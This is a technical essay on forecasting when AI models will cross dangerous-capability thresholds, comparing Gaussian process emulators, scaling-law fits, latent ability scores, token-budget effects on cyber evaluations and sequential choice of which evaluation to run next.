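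Costa's gaps are gaps in the public record. Developers have their own training logs, private evaluations and inference budgets, and they can test saved versions of a model during training. Versions of the same model can differ considerably. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated cyberattack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. An outsider's table with one row per model name would not show this difference. For compute and data, the first premise is therefore much more plausible for a developer forecasting its own models than for a regulator working from published figures.

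### Replacing the inputs with latent scores

Ruan and colleagues found a way round missing compute figures in 2024. They assumed that a few underlying abilities determine a model's results on many tests, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities:

S ≈ θ log C + ν

log-odds of error ≈ βᵀS + α

S is a short list of ability scores for one model. The constants θ and ν belong to the model's family, while β and α belong to the test the analyst wants to predict. An analyst who can estimate S from other tests needs only the second equation and can ignore C.

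"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" estimated the capabilities of 77 models in 21 families from their results on common benchmarks. Principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of results that capture most of the differences between models, reduced the results to three scores that explained about 97% of the variation. The first score, a measure of general ability, explained nearly 80% and rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute within each family. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, the paper accurately predicted GPT-4's results on tests of agents, although OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute.

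Pimpale and colleagues later compared such scores with the raw inputs on 38 models. On benchmarks scored from 0 to 1, their typical prediction error was 0.068 with the first component, 0.080 with Elo ratings (which come from users' choices between pairs of answers), 0.102 with compute and 0.146 with release date. To predict the best models' results ahead of release, they had to predict the ability score first. Release date worked better than compute for this, with an error of 0.082 against 0.105. They suggest that the date reflects algorithmic improvements as well as growth in compute. Their later forecasts, one for low elicitation and one for high, use dates and Elo ratings because developers of most frontier models no longer publish compute.

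More recent work often uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) describes a version in which the log-odds that a model answers a question correctly are aθ − b, where θ is the model's ability, b reflects the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Models can then be placed on the same scale without all answering the same questions. Costa reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has combined the method with fixed agent software and token budgets, but also cites simulations in which small or clustered samples of models made the rankings unstable. Epoch AI now has an ability score for cyber tasks alone. In October 2026, its *Data Insights* reported that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on this score, had matched the best closed models of six to seven months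 earlier.

Latent scores can fill gaps in a table of existing models, but nobody can calculate one for a future model. A forecaster must first extrapolate the score, and the emulator was weak at extrapolation. General ability may also be a poor guide to a specific danger if developers start filtering related material out of their training data. A score for one domain, such as Epoch AI's, reduces this problem.

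### Elicitation effort

Evaluators choose the elicitation effort, so they can measure and vary it without training anything. METR (2026) describes a model's ability as a function s(x) that gives the score for each level of expenditure x. One score at a reasonable budget is enough if the curve flattens early, but if it keeps rising, the score depends on how much the evaluator spent.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured these curves at AISI in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly. Each model attempted each task ten times, and in half of the attempts it learned whether its answers were correct. The table shows the average gain over the largest budget in common use.

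| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | New budget, tokens | Gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

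The first two gains varied between models by almost as much as their average, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues also used AISI's earlier results on 71 cyber tasks, in which all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit.

In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, each doubling of the token budget raised models' success rate on cyber tasks by about the same number of percentage points. Models failed about 8% of the tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens but solved them with 50 million. Runs with the larger limit cost about $10 on average, so five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $3,500 per model. A company or a government can afford that, but the cost grows quickly if harder tasks need billions of tokens.

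In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, frontier models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks is roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The same models would therefore be well below an 8-hour threshold at the smaller budget and well above it at the larger one. If the horizon follows a power law between those budgets, they would cross the threshold at about 21 million tokens. For models released over the past year, the measured trend in time horizon was also about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third.

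Tokens are only one part of elicitation effort. McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions on Humanity's Last Exam added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it was not. Splitting a fixed budget into ten separate attempts raised the chance of at least one success on that benchmark from 42% to 61%, but it lowered the result on FrontierMath for three of the newer models. The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, can matter more than repeated submissions or splitting the budget. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on a software benchmark with the simple scaffold Pimpale and colleagues used, and 62.2% with the best public scaffold.

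Spending more doesn't always improve results. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares Cybench, an offensive cyber benchmark, with a defensive one in which agents investigate attacks. Success rose with spending on Cybench, but extra budget brought no meaningful improvement on the defensive benchmark. The top-scoring model there, Claude Opus 4.8, cost less and used fewer tokens than some weaker models.

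Elicitation also interacts with training compute. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times as many inference tokens to reach the same score. The figures for one set of science questions, 1.6 million tokens against 111,300, imply a ratio of about 14. Extra tokens can make up for less training compute only up to a point, because a smaller model stops improving beyond some budget. The effect of extra tokens also varies by task. For two OpenAI models that differed ninefold in training compute, each extra token helped the larger one about five times as much on a scientific coding test, but helped the smaller one more on a different benchmark. A kernel that adds an effect of compute to an effect of tokens would therefore be wrong. Multiplying a compute kernel by a token kernel allows the effects to interact, but the emulator then needs results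 from large and small models at both high and low token budgets.

Published scores usually omit elicitation effort. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources of benchmark results and found that 69% gave no token budget, 77% gave no time limit and 56% did not state the number of attempts per task. Elicitation effort is the easiest of the three inputs to measure, and anyone who runs an evaluation could report it.

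### Scores as lower bounds

If a model runs out of tokens before it solves a task, the evaluator learns only that the model needed more tokens than the budget allowed. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Jo and Wilson point out that prompts, settings and context shift scores systematically instead of scattering them randomly around the true ability. The usual noise term doesn't account for either problem.

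An emulator can represent a lower bound by changing the likelihood. For an ordinary result y, the likelihood is highest when the curve passes through y and falls off on both sides. For a censored result, the analyst replaces it with

Φ((f(x) − y)/τ)

where f(x) is the fully elicited score, τ is the noise standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative normal probability. This is close to 0 if the curve passes far below y and close to 1 if it passes anywhere far above. The result rules out low curves but doesn't distinguish between moderately high and very high ones. The exact prediction formulas no longer apply, so the analyst needs an approximation. If every result in the sample is a lower bound, the upper end of the forecast depends almost entirely on the mean function and the kernel.

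Evaluators can reduce the problem by recording why each run stopped. McFadyen and colleagues found that, in attempts without feedback, 34.5% of TerminalBench runs ran out of tokens, compared with 5.8% of FrontierMath runs. Most of these FrontierMath runs ended because the model kept repeating an answer. Providing more tokens is an obvious next step for TerminalBench, but on FrontierMath the model may have reached its limit or may need a better scaffold.

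### Combining cheap and expensive evaluations

AISI says it is developing methods to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs. Engineers have long had a similar problem with simulators that come in a fast, crude version and a slow, accurate one. In 2000, a year before their work on calibration, Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed what engineers now call a multi-fidelity emulator:

f_full(x) = ρ f_cheap(x) + δ(x)

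The expensive result is the cheap result, f_cheap, times a constant ρ, plus a correction δ. f_cheap and δ are independent Gaussian processes. If their kernels are k_cheap and k_δ, two expensive results have covariance ρ²k_cheap + k_δ, and an expensive result has covariance ρk_cheap with a cheap one. The analyst can therefore put all the results in one list and use the ordinary prediction formulas. Costa's link between test versions is a simple case in which ρ is the slope, 1.206, and δ is constant.

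Suppose an evaluator has tested seven models with 2.5 million tokens per task, and two of them also with 50 million. The success rates are:

| Log₁₀ compute | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3% | |
| 24.5 | 4% | |
| 25 | 7% | 12% |
| 25.5 | 10% | |
| 26 | 17% | 35% |
| 26.5 | 25% | |
| 27 | 38% | to predict |

In log-odds, the cheap scores at 25, 26 and 27 are −2.6, −1.6 and −0.5, and the expensive scores at 25 and 26 are −2.0 and −0.6. To keep the arithmetic short, the example ignores noise and sets ρ to 1, so the correction is 0.6 at 25 and 1.0 at 26. The evaluator assumes the correction has a mean of 0.8, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a squared-exponential kernel with a length-scale of 1.

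For the model at 27, the formula gives weights of −0.37 and 0.83 to the two departures from the mean, −0.2 and 0.2. This raises the predicted correction to 1.04, with a standard deviation of 0.37. The predicted log-odds are −0.5 + 1.04 = 0.54, which is a success rate of 63%, with a 95% interval from 45% to 78%. For comparison, we can fit an emulator to only the two expensive results, using their average as its mean and the earlier signal standard deviation of 1.5. It predicts 39%, with an interval from 7% to 85%.

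Nearly all of this improvement comes from the single low-effort run on the model at 27. Under Kennedy and O'Hagan's assumptions, once a model's low-effort score is known exactly, other models' low-effort scores add no information about its high-effort score. They become useful when the scores are noisy, or when the evaluator wants a prediction for an untested model. For an untested model, the emulator must first extrapolate the low-effort scores, so the choice of trend again dominates the forecast.

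Two expensive runs are also too few to determine ρ or how much the correction varies. With ρ = 1.4 and a constant correction of 1.64, the emulator fits both runs exactly but predicts 72% instead of 63%. If the correction's standard deviation were 1 instead of 0.5, the interval would run from 29% to 88%.

There is some evidence that small runs can predict the results of larger ones. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) uses a Gaussian process to extend learning curves beyond the training already done. On synthetic curves, this brought the estimated scaling law much closer to the true one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) predicts how often a model will misbehave across up to a thousand times more queries than the evaluators tried. Both methods rely on a regular pattern continuing from the smaller scale to the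 larger one.

Runs with a small token budget can mislead because they cut off the longest tasks first, and these may be the ones that matter for a threshold. AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones" would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. At 2.5 million, a model that could finish with more tokens and one that never could would both score zero for completion. Partial credit for intermediate steps helps only if it predicts completion.

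The value of extra tokens can also change between model generations. AISI finds that newer models gain more from large token budgets than older ones. If the correction for the model at 27 were 2 instead of the predicted 1.04, its success rate with 50 million tokens would be 82%, which is outside the 95% interval. Its low-budget score would still be 38%, so the evaluator would have no warning. Testing the newest model with 50 million tokens would reveal the change, but the emulator was supposed to replace that test.

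A weakness shared by both kinds of run is harder to detect. If every evaluation uses the same poor scaffold, the emulator may accurately predict the scores from expensive runs even though those scores are all too low. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores with the two scaffolds differ by about 1.2 in log-odds, which is more than the example's entire correction for a twentyfold increase in tokens.

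## Gaussian processes compared with scaling-law fits

An emulator's forecast far from its data depends mostly on its mean function, which can be a scaling law. The two methods are therefore more similar than they seem. An analyst who fits a scaling law trusts its formula completely, while one who uses a Gaussian process can choose how much to trust it, if at all.

### What each method assumes

The most common scaling law is

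y = ax^(−b) + c

where x is compute, data or model size, y is the loss or error rate, and c is a floor that y approaches as x grows. The results determine only the constants a, b and c. If c is zero, the law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with slope −b. A success rate has a ceiling as well as a floor, so it needs an S-shaped curve, usually the logistic function. A logistic curve that runs from 0% to 100% is a straight line in log-odds.

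A Gaussian process assumes a degree of smoothness instead of a formula, but an analyst can combine the two methods:

f(x) = m(x) + δ(x)

Here m is the scaling law, with constants to be estimated, and δ is a Gaussian process with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If σ is zero, every kernel value in the prediction formulas is zero, and only m(x) remains. The scaling law is therefore the special case in which the analyst is certain that the formula is correct. The straight-line emulator in the three-evaluation example had this form, with a logistic scaling law as its mean and σ above zero.

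A scaling-law fit can also have error bars if an analyst puts a probability distribution on a, b and c and carries it through to the forecast. These error bars cover uncertainty about the constants, but not the chance that the formula itself is wrong, which δ accounts for.

### Five, 30 and 300 results

The choice of σ is a tradeoff between bias, the error that remains no matter how many results there are, and variance, the error that comes from having only a few noisy results.

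Suppose an evaluator spreads tests evenly over a hundredfold range of compute, then forecasts the score of a model with a hundred times more compute than the largest one tested. The noise standard deviation is again 0.3 in log-odds. The true curve bends down slightly, falling below a straight line by 0.1 times the squared distance from the middle of the range (in powers of ten). Across the tested range, it stays within 0.07 of the best straight line. The evaluator fits both a straight line and an emulator with a linear mean, a Matérn 3/2 kernel, a length-scale of 1 and a σ of 0.5.

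| Results | Line's stated standard deviation | Line's error because of the bend | Emulator's stated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.85 | at least 0.76 |
| 30 | 0.28 | 0.86 | at least 0.57 |
| 300 | 0.09 | 0.87 | at least 0.50 |

With five results, the line's error is about 1.5 of its stated standard deviations, which is unsurprising. With 300 results, the error is the same size but equals more than nine stated standard deviations, because the extra tests greatly reduce the line's stated uncertainty without reducing its bias.

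The emulator's central forecast is off by about the same amount, because two length-scales beyond the data it has returned to the emulator's own straight line. But the emulator's uncertainty is wide enough that the error is less than two standard deviations, so a 95% interval contains the truth. If the true curve is straight, though, the interval is more than five times too wide. More tests in the same range cannot narrow it much. Even knowing the curve's height and slope exactly at the edge of the data would remove only 3% of the variance of δ two length-scales away.

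The evaluator also cannot easily tell which case applies, because even with 300 results the estimated bend would typically be only 1.7 standard errors from zero. With five results, the evaluator can hardly estimate more than a line, so a simple formula is sensible and its variance is the main concern. By 300 results, nearly all the risk comes from the choice of formula.

### Thirty learning curves

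Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws*, used a Gaussian process to estimate a scaling law without training all the models that the fit would normally require. Their data came from 30 nanoGPT models (small language models of a standard design) trained on 10 billion tokens of web text. The models formed a grid of five widths and six depths from 8 to 48 layers. They kept 11 points from each model's learning curve, which records loss during training.

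They used a latent-variable multi-output Gaussian process, in which every learning curve is a separate output of one joint process. The curves vary around a shared mean curve, which is itself a Gaussian process fitted to the data. Each width has hidden coordinates, estimated during fitting, and widths with similar coordinates have strongly correlated curves. The process can therefore predict the whole learning curve of a model that nobody has trained from the curves of models with similar width or depth.

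Schram and colleagues then pooled the real and predicted curves, took the lowest loss at each level of compute, and fitted a power law between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations. The Gaussian process fills in the missing curves, and the power law extrapolates. They hid different parts of the grid in three splits. T1 hides only the five largest models, while Quad and Tri leave much less compute in the training set.

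| Split | Operations used for training curves | Share of full cost | Average error in loss | Error of rival Gaussian process | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quad | 1.28 × 10²⁰ | 21% | 0.12 | 0.20 | −0.043 ± 0.002 |
| Tri | 2.06 × 10²⁰ | 34% | 0.10 | 0.19 | −0.052 ± 0.005 |
| T1 | 5.15 × 10²⁰ | 85% | 0.12 | 0.18 | −0.059 ± 0.006 |
| Full grid | 6.08 × 10²⁰ | 100% | | | −0.056 |

The comparison model is a hierarchical Gaussian process without the hidden coordinates that link widths. The model with those coordinates kept its advantage when Schram and colleagues swapped the roles of width and depth, but on a smaller grid of 12 models both had an average error of 0.21. Two Bayesian neural networks did far worse, with average errors between 2.7 and 3.1 on models whose final losses lie between about 2.6 and 3.4. Schram and colleagues attribute this to the small sample, since earlier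 work with such networks used at least 256 configurations.

At the end of training, which matters most for a scaling law, the average error was between 0.05 and 0.07. That is about as much as the widest model improved when it went from 32 layers to 48. The Gaussian process can therefore roughly predict a large model's final performance, but it may not reliably distinguish between similar designs.

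The scaling-law experiment does not compare the Gaussian process with a power law fitted directly to the available curves, so it does not show whether the process was worth its added complexity. A separate experiment on machine translation includes a closer comparison. When the Gaussian process was used to extend the learning curves of the largest of three models, its error was consistently lower than that of an average of several fitted formulas, including a power law. The best single formula might have been more accurate than the average.

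### A narrow interval around the wrong slope

The Quad slope differs from the full-grid slope by 0.013, more than six times its stated spread of 0.002. That spread measures only how much the slope varies when the process is fitted ten times to the same curves. It leaves out any error that all ten fits share, such as error from the lack of data on larger models. As a result, the Quad split has the narrowest interval despite having the least data and the largest error. The other two splits have wider intervals, and both include the full-grid slope.

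A small difference in slope produces a large difference in the forecast after extrapolation. A model reaches a loss of 2.0 at about 7 × 10²¹ operations under the full-grid law but needs roughly ten times as many under the Quad law. A developer who used the Quad law and tripled its training compute every year would expect that loss about two years too late, and even the favourable end of the interval would correct little of the delay. Because the interval is narrow, the developer would also lack the reason a wide one gives to prepare early or to train one more model before relying on the forecast.

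Schram and colleagues also used the Gaussian process to choose which model to train next. They started with the shallowest model of each width and repeatedly added the curve whose predictions varied most across the ten fits. This gave more consistent scaling laws than a random order, and it matched the accuracy of training the largest models first while using less compute. Training the smallest models first eventually gave a lower average error for the same compute, but with more variation between fits. Choosing the most uncertain curve relies on the spread between fits, which was misleading in the Quad split, so it may miss curves that all ten fits get wrong in the same way.

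### Learning what curves look like

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared a Gaussian process with scaling laws more directly in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. They gave each method the first part of a curve and scored its predictions for the rest. The curves include 72 from image classification, 44 from language tasks, 192 from a large collection of language-model training runs, and 16 with double descent, in which error falls, rises and falls again. The errors below are on a logarithmic scale, so an error of 0.10 means a typical prediction was off by about 10%.

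| Method | Images | Language | Training-run collection | Double descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law without a floor | 0.105 | 0.059 | 0.073 | 0.114 |
| Power law with a floor | 0.082 | 0.037 | 0.055 | 0.114 |
| Broken power law | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.100 | 0.047 |
| Gaussian process with a deep kernel | 0.197 | 0.067 | 0.101 | 0.143 |
| Prior-data fitted network | 0.028 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.033 |

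The Gaussian process did worse than the simplest power law on all four sets. Its kernel was flexible, with a small neural network transforming the input first, but it contained no information about how scaling curves usually behave. On two of the sets it sometimes predicted negative values, which are impossible for an error rate or a loss. This is fairly strong evidence against extrapolating with a Gaussian process that has no suitable trend, but Lee and colleagues did not test one with a power-law mean.

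The prior-data fitted network, which had the lowest error on every set, starts from a probability distribution over curves, as a Gaussian process does. But its designers can use any distribution that a computer can sample from, even one with no convenient formula. Lee and colleagues generated 1.6 million synthetic curves from power laws and related shapes, some with sudden changes of slope and some with a rising section in the middle. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the hidden part of each curve from the visible part. Given a new curve, the network outputs a distribution for later points in a single pass, without further fitting.

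Changing the synthetic curves used to train the network showed the trade-off between bias and variance. Adding curves with rising sections cut the error on double descent from 0.051 to 0.033, but raised it on the language tasks from 0.015 to 0.019. The language curves are simple, and training on more unusual curves made the network slightly worse at predicting them. On some language tasks, a well-chosen formula beat the network.

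The network's uncertainty was usually better calibrated than that of formulas with probability distributions on their constants, although one such formula did better on images. However, when a synthetic curve was still falling where its visible part ended, Lee and colleagues never let it break from its trend in the hidden part. They reasoned that nobody could predict such a break and that allowing for one would make the intervals too wide. This is reasonable when the aim is a low average error, but for a dangerous capability, an unpredictable break may be the outcome that matters most, and the network's intervals deliberately leave it out.

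### When no single formula fits

Loss usually falls smoothly with compute, but scores on individual tests may rise, level off or get worse. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, argue that no simple family of formulas can describe all these patterns. They built NeuNeu, a neural network trained on 9,504 accuracy curves from real training runs (144 runs, each scored on 66 tests) instead of synthetic curves. Its inputs are the accuracies so far, the compute between them, and the probabilities that the language model assigns to each of 256,000 words of text. It predicts quantiles for accuracy later in the run.

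Given the first 20% of a run, NeuNeu predicted later accuracy with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic scaling law fitted separately to each test. Hu and colleagues gave the logistic law an advantage by supplying the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict. NeuNeu also picked the better of two training runs 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic law. Its 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the results, which is close to calibrated.

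About 90% of the improvement came from replacing the formula with a network that uses past accuracies, and the rest came from the word probabilities. The logistic law's error was about four times as large on model families outside the training data as on familiar ones, so constants that are accurate for one training recipe can be badly wrong for another.

The best argument for nonparametric methods is that analysts who fit formulas must choose one for each test, often from a few early results that several formulas fit equally well. More flexible formulas still require choices. With broken power laws, for example, the analyst must choose the number of breaks. Lee and colleagues tried four reasonable procedures for fitting them, and the error on double descent ranged from 0.038 to 0.099. An error bar from the chosen fit does not include this variation.

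NeuNeu's success depends on thousands of complete accuracy curves, and no comparable archive exists for cyber or biological evaluations. A developer might train such a network on ordinary tests and apply it to tests of dangerous capabilities. Hu and colleagues found some support for this approach when they left 13 of the 66 tests out of the training data and the error on those tests was no higher. However, all 66 are classification tests, and open-ended tasks such as exploiting a software vulnerability may follow different patterns. The forecasts also cover only the rest of a training run already under way, a fivefold increase in compute, whereas threshold forecasts usually concern a model whose training has not begun.

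### The case for a formula

With thousands of results, a flexible method should have a clear advantage over a formula, but Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found none. They collected scores on six tests for thousands of open-weight models, including about 2,400 that they evaluated themselves. For each test they estimated a capability boundary, the score that only 2% of models with a given amount of pre-training compute exceed. This is closer to what a threshold forecast needs than an average is, because the highest scores come from models with unusually effective post-training. Their boundary is a saturating curve:

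q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + βz))

where z is the logarithm of pre-training compute, y₀ is the floor, y₀ + L is the ceiling, and β controls how steeply the score rises.

Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods between 2022 and March 2025. They fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next, only at levels of compute that occurred in both. A well-placed boundary should have 98% of the new models below it. The saturating curve missed this target by 2.2 percentage points on average and a more flexible spline by 2.4, so the choice between them made almost no difference. A flat line that ignored compute missed it by 3.6.

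Time mattered more on some tests than others. The boundary stayed within about two percentage points of its target on four of the six tests (BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR), which cover knowledge and several kinds of reasoning. It moved on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, which tests instruction following. The maths boundary rose mainly for models with a lot of compute. When Zhang and colleagues evaluated newer models, released up to March 2026, the old boundaries still held on most tests, and maths was again the main exception.

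In a separate fit by model size, the best attainable maths score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. Part of the increase may reflect longer training, because this fit holds the number of parameters constant but not the compute. An analyst who knew the right shape of curve for maths would still have forecast the later scores badly, because the curve's constants were changing. A Gaussian process with compute as its only input would have had the same problem.

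Offensive cyber tasks may be more like maths than like MMLU-Pro. Cyber and maths tasks often have answers that a computer can check, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Virology questions that mostly test knowledge may have a more stable boundary. If so, a developer should trust the same formula less for its cyber timeline than for its biology timeline.

A formula still has the advantages that it gives a definite forecast beyond the data from only a handful of results and that other people can check its constants. If several developers estimate similar exponents, or the next three models match the law's predictions, confidence in the law should grow. A Gaussian process that has returned to its mean with a large σ is compatible with almost any next result, so it is much harder to refute.

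*ScAn-Bench* (2026) tests how well formulas extrapolate loss under controlled conditions. It replaces real training with an emulator, a statistical predictor fitted to 4,524 checkpoints of language models and 8,024 of models that combine images and text. The emulator simulates a hundred language-model runs in 17 seconds on a CPU, while real runs would take about 3,500 hours on a GPU. Each method received results up to a compute limit and had to predict the best loss at 20 times that limit.

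The comparison is between a simple power law in compute and the widely used "Chinchilla" formula

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and the other five symbols are constants to estimate. The Chinchilla formula predicted loss better overall, but no combination of formula and sampling method was best on both types of model. When a search algorithm called CARBS chose the training runs, the Chinchilla formula was much more accurate for image-and-text models, while the power law was more accurate for language models.

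*ScAn-Bench* also weakens the claim that anyone can check a formula's constants. Different sets of five constants can fit the observed losses almost equally well, so a good fit does not show that any one set is right. Constants are a useful check only when the data are good enough to determine them. Poorly determined constants caused errors when the benchmark used the formula to predict the best model size, which depends on ratios between them. A simple power law fitted directly to the best sizes did better, provided that the runs covered the range systematically.

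The main comparison in *ScAn-Bench* includes no Gaussian process extrapolator, so it cannot show whether Gaussian processes or scaling-law formulas extrapolate better. The only direct evidence here is the test by Lee and colleagues, which favours formulas over a Gaussian process without a scaling-law trend. The obvious next experiment is to add a Gaussian process with a power-law or Chinchilla mean to the benchmark and check how often its intervals contain the true loss at 20 times the compute.

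### From loss on small models to dangerous capabilities

Some of these findings should carry over to forecasts of dangerous capabilities. Schram and colleagues could predict the curves of untrained models because related models had related curves. A developer could similarly treat maths, coding and cyber scores as correlated outputs of one process, and use frequent maths and coding tests to help predict cyber scores, which are tested rarely. A saturating curve is a natural starting point for any success rate, including one on a cyber test. If the spread between fits is too narrow for loss, which is easy to measure, there is little reason to trust it for a quantity that is harder to measure.

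These numbers do not carry over to dangerous capability evaluations. Schram and colleagues fitted their law only up to 10²⁰ operations, a millionth of the compute of the largest model in the three-evaluation example. Loss is also unusually easy to forecast because it is an average over many tokens, developers can record it throughout training, and every model in a controlled study uses nearly the same training recipe. A dangerous capability evaluation gives one noisy score for a finished model, and the next model may have a different recipe. Even with a perfect forecast of loss, we would not know how loss translates into ability, since scores on some tests break from the trend.

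Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, where curve-fitting works poorly. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasting methods on 682 real training runs, again showing each method the first 20%. A score of 0 is equivalent to repeating the last observed value, and 1 is a perfect forecast. Among the methods in the main comparison that used only the curve, the best was an earlier prior-data fitted network, which scored 0.66 on pre-training and 0.55 on fine-tuning. No such method scored above 0.13 on reinforcement learning, or above 0.07 on 211 runs by community developers, which had sparser and noisier records.

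Methods trained on past runs did not solve the problem. A version of NeuNeu without the word probabilities scored 0.35 on pre-training and 0.15 on fine-tuning, but these were mostly loss curves, and NeuNeu was built for accuracy curves. Another predictor scored 0.79 when its training data included runs from the same experiment, but 0.28 when it did not. Interpolating within a known recipe was again much easier than predicting results for a new one.

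Language models did better on the difficult runs. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 on reinforcement learning and 0.31 on the community runs. On reinforcement learning, about a third of its advantage over the best curve-fitting method came from descriptions of the experiment and excerpts of its code. An emulator with only numerical inputs cannot use this information unless an analyst encodes it, for example by changing the mean function when a developer adopts a new training method.

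A Gaussian process with a logistic mean is a reasonable compromise for a developer with only six evaluations. Six results cannot determine σ, but ordinary tests with long records can help. The developer can fit a logistic curve to the older scores on each test, measure how much later scores differ from the curve at ten or a hundred times the compute, and choose σ to match those differences. This assumes that the dangerous capability will depart from its trend about as much as the ordinary ones did. Zhang and colleagues found large differences between tests, so a developer preparing a cyber forecast should give more weight to maths and coding tests than to general knowledge tests.

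## Choosing which evaluation to run next

Engineers often value an emulator more for helping them choose the next expensive run than for its predictions. They start with a few runs spread over the range of inputs and fit an emulator to the results. Then they use it to choose one more run, refit it with the new result, and repeat until the budget is spent. Statisticians call this sequential design.

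Bingham, Ranjan and Welch (2016), in *Design of Computer Experiments for Optimization, Estimation of Function Contours*, give an example with a simulator of tidal power in the Bay of Fundy, Nova Scotia. They had the simulated output of a turbine at 533 locations on a grid, but gave the emulator only 20 of them. The best of the 20 produced 109.7 megawatts. They then used the emulator to choose the next location, where it predicted 123.5 megawatts. The simulated output there was 159.7 megawatts, the highest on the grid.

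The emulator found the best site with a single extra run, but the result was 6.4 standard errors above the prediction, which showed that its error bars there were far too narrow. The first 20 runs were at sites where power changes slowly from place to place, so the emulator underestimated how sharply power could rise elsewhere.

### Three aims, three rules

An engineer who wants to know the function everywhere can next run the input with the largest predictive standard deviation. With an ordinary Gaussian process, this produces a nearly even spread of runs, according to *Gaussian process single-index models as emulators for computer experiments* (2010). If the kernel settings are fixed, the engineer can plan every run in advance, because the predictive variance does not depend on the results.

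Finding the best input, such as the best site for a turbine, calls for a different rule, expected improvement. This is the average amount by which a new result would beat the best one so far, counting zero if it fails to:

EI = (μ − y_best) Φ(u) + s φ(u), with u = (μ − y_best)/s

Here μ and s are the emulator's mean and standard deviation at the candidate input, Φ is the cumulative normal probability and φ is the normal density. The first term is larger for inputs with high predictions, and the second is larger for inputs with uncertain predictions.

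A third aim, called level-set or contour estimation, is to find the inputs at which the output crosses a fixed level. Bingham and colleagues illustrate it with a simulator of the Colima volcano in Mexico, whose inputs are the volume of the flow and the friction of the ground. Engineers want to know which combinations send a flow at least one metre deep through a critical location, so they gain little from learning whether a harmless flow would be 10 or 20 centimetres deep.

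Finding which models are above a capability threshold is a problem of this third kind. A developer can tolerate large errors in its estimates for models that are clearly on one side of the threshold. Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, warn that rules for reducing uncertainty everywhere can waste runs far from the threshold.

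### A boundary-seeking rule, step by step

Bingham and colleagues describe a rule that Ranjan, Bingham and Michailidis published in 2008. For a threshold a, it works as follows.

1. For each candidate, take the emulator's mean μ and standard deviation s.
2. Mark out a window around the threshold that extends κs on each side. This example uses κ = 2.
3. Give each possible result y a value of (κs)² − (y − a)² if it falls inside the window, and zero if it falls outside.
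4. Average that value over the emulator's distribution for y.
5. Run the candidate with the highest average.

The average has an exact formula. Bect, Ginsbourger and colleagues (2010), in *Sequential design of computer experiments*, corrected a mistake in the original version. With t = (a − μ)/s, t₊ = t + κ and t₋ = t − κ, it is

score = s² × [(κ² − 1 − t²)(Φ(t₊) − Φ(t₋)) − 2t(φ(t₊) − φ(t₋)) + t₊φ(t₊) − t₋φ(t₋)]

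The expression in square brackets depends only on t, the distance to the threshold in standard deviations, and is largest when the candidate's value is equally likely to be above or below the threshold. The score is therefore high only if the emulator's prediction is uncertain and the value could plausibly be on either side of the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate (zero in log-odds), and an evaluator can choose among four untested combinations of model and token budget.

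| Candidate | Predicted log-odds | Standard deviation | Chance of being above threshold | Boundary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1 | 0.2 | 31% | 0.12 |
| B | −0.6 | 0.8 | 23% | 1.72 |
| C | −3.0 | 1.2 | 0.6% | 0.84 |
| D | 1.5 | 0.4 | over 99.9% | 0.01 |

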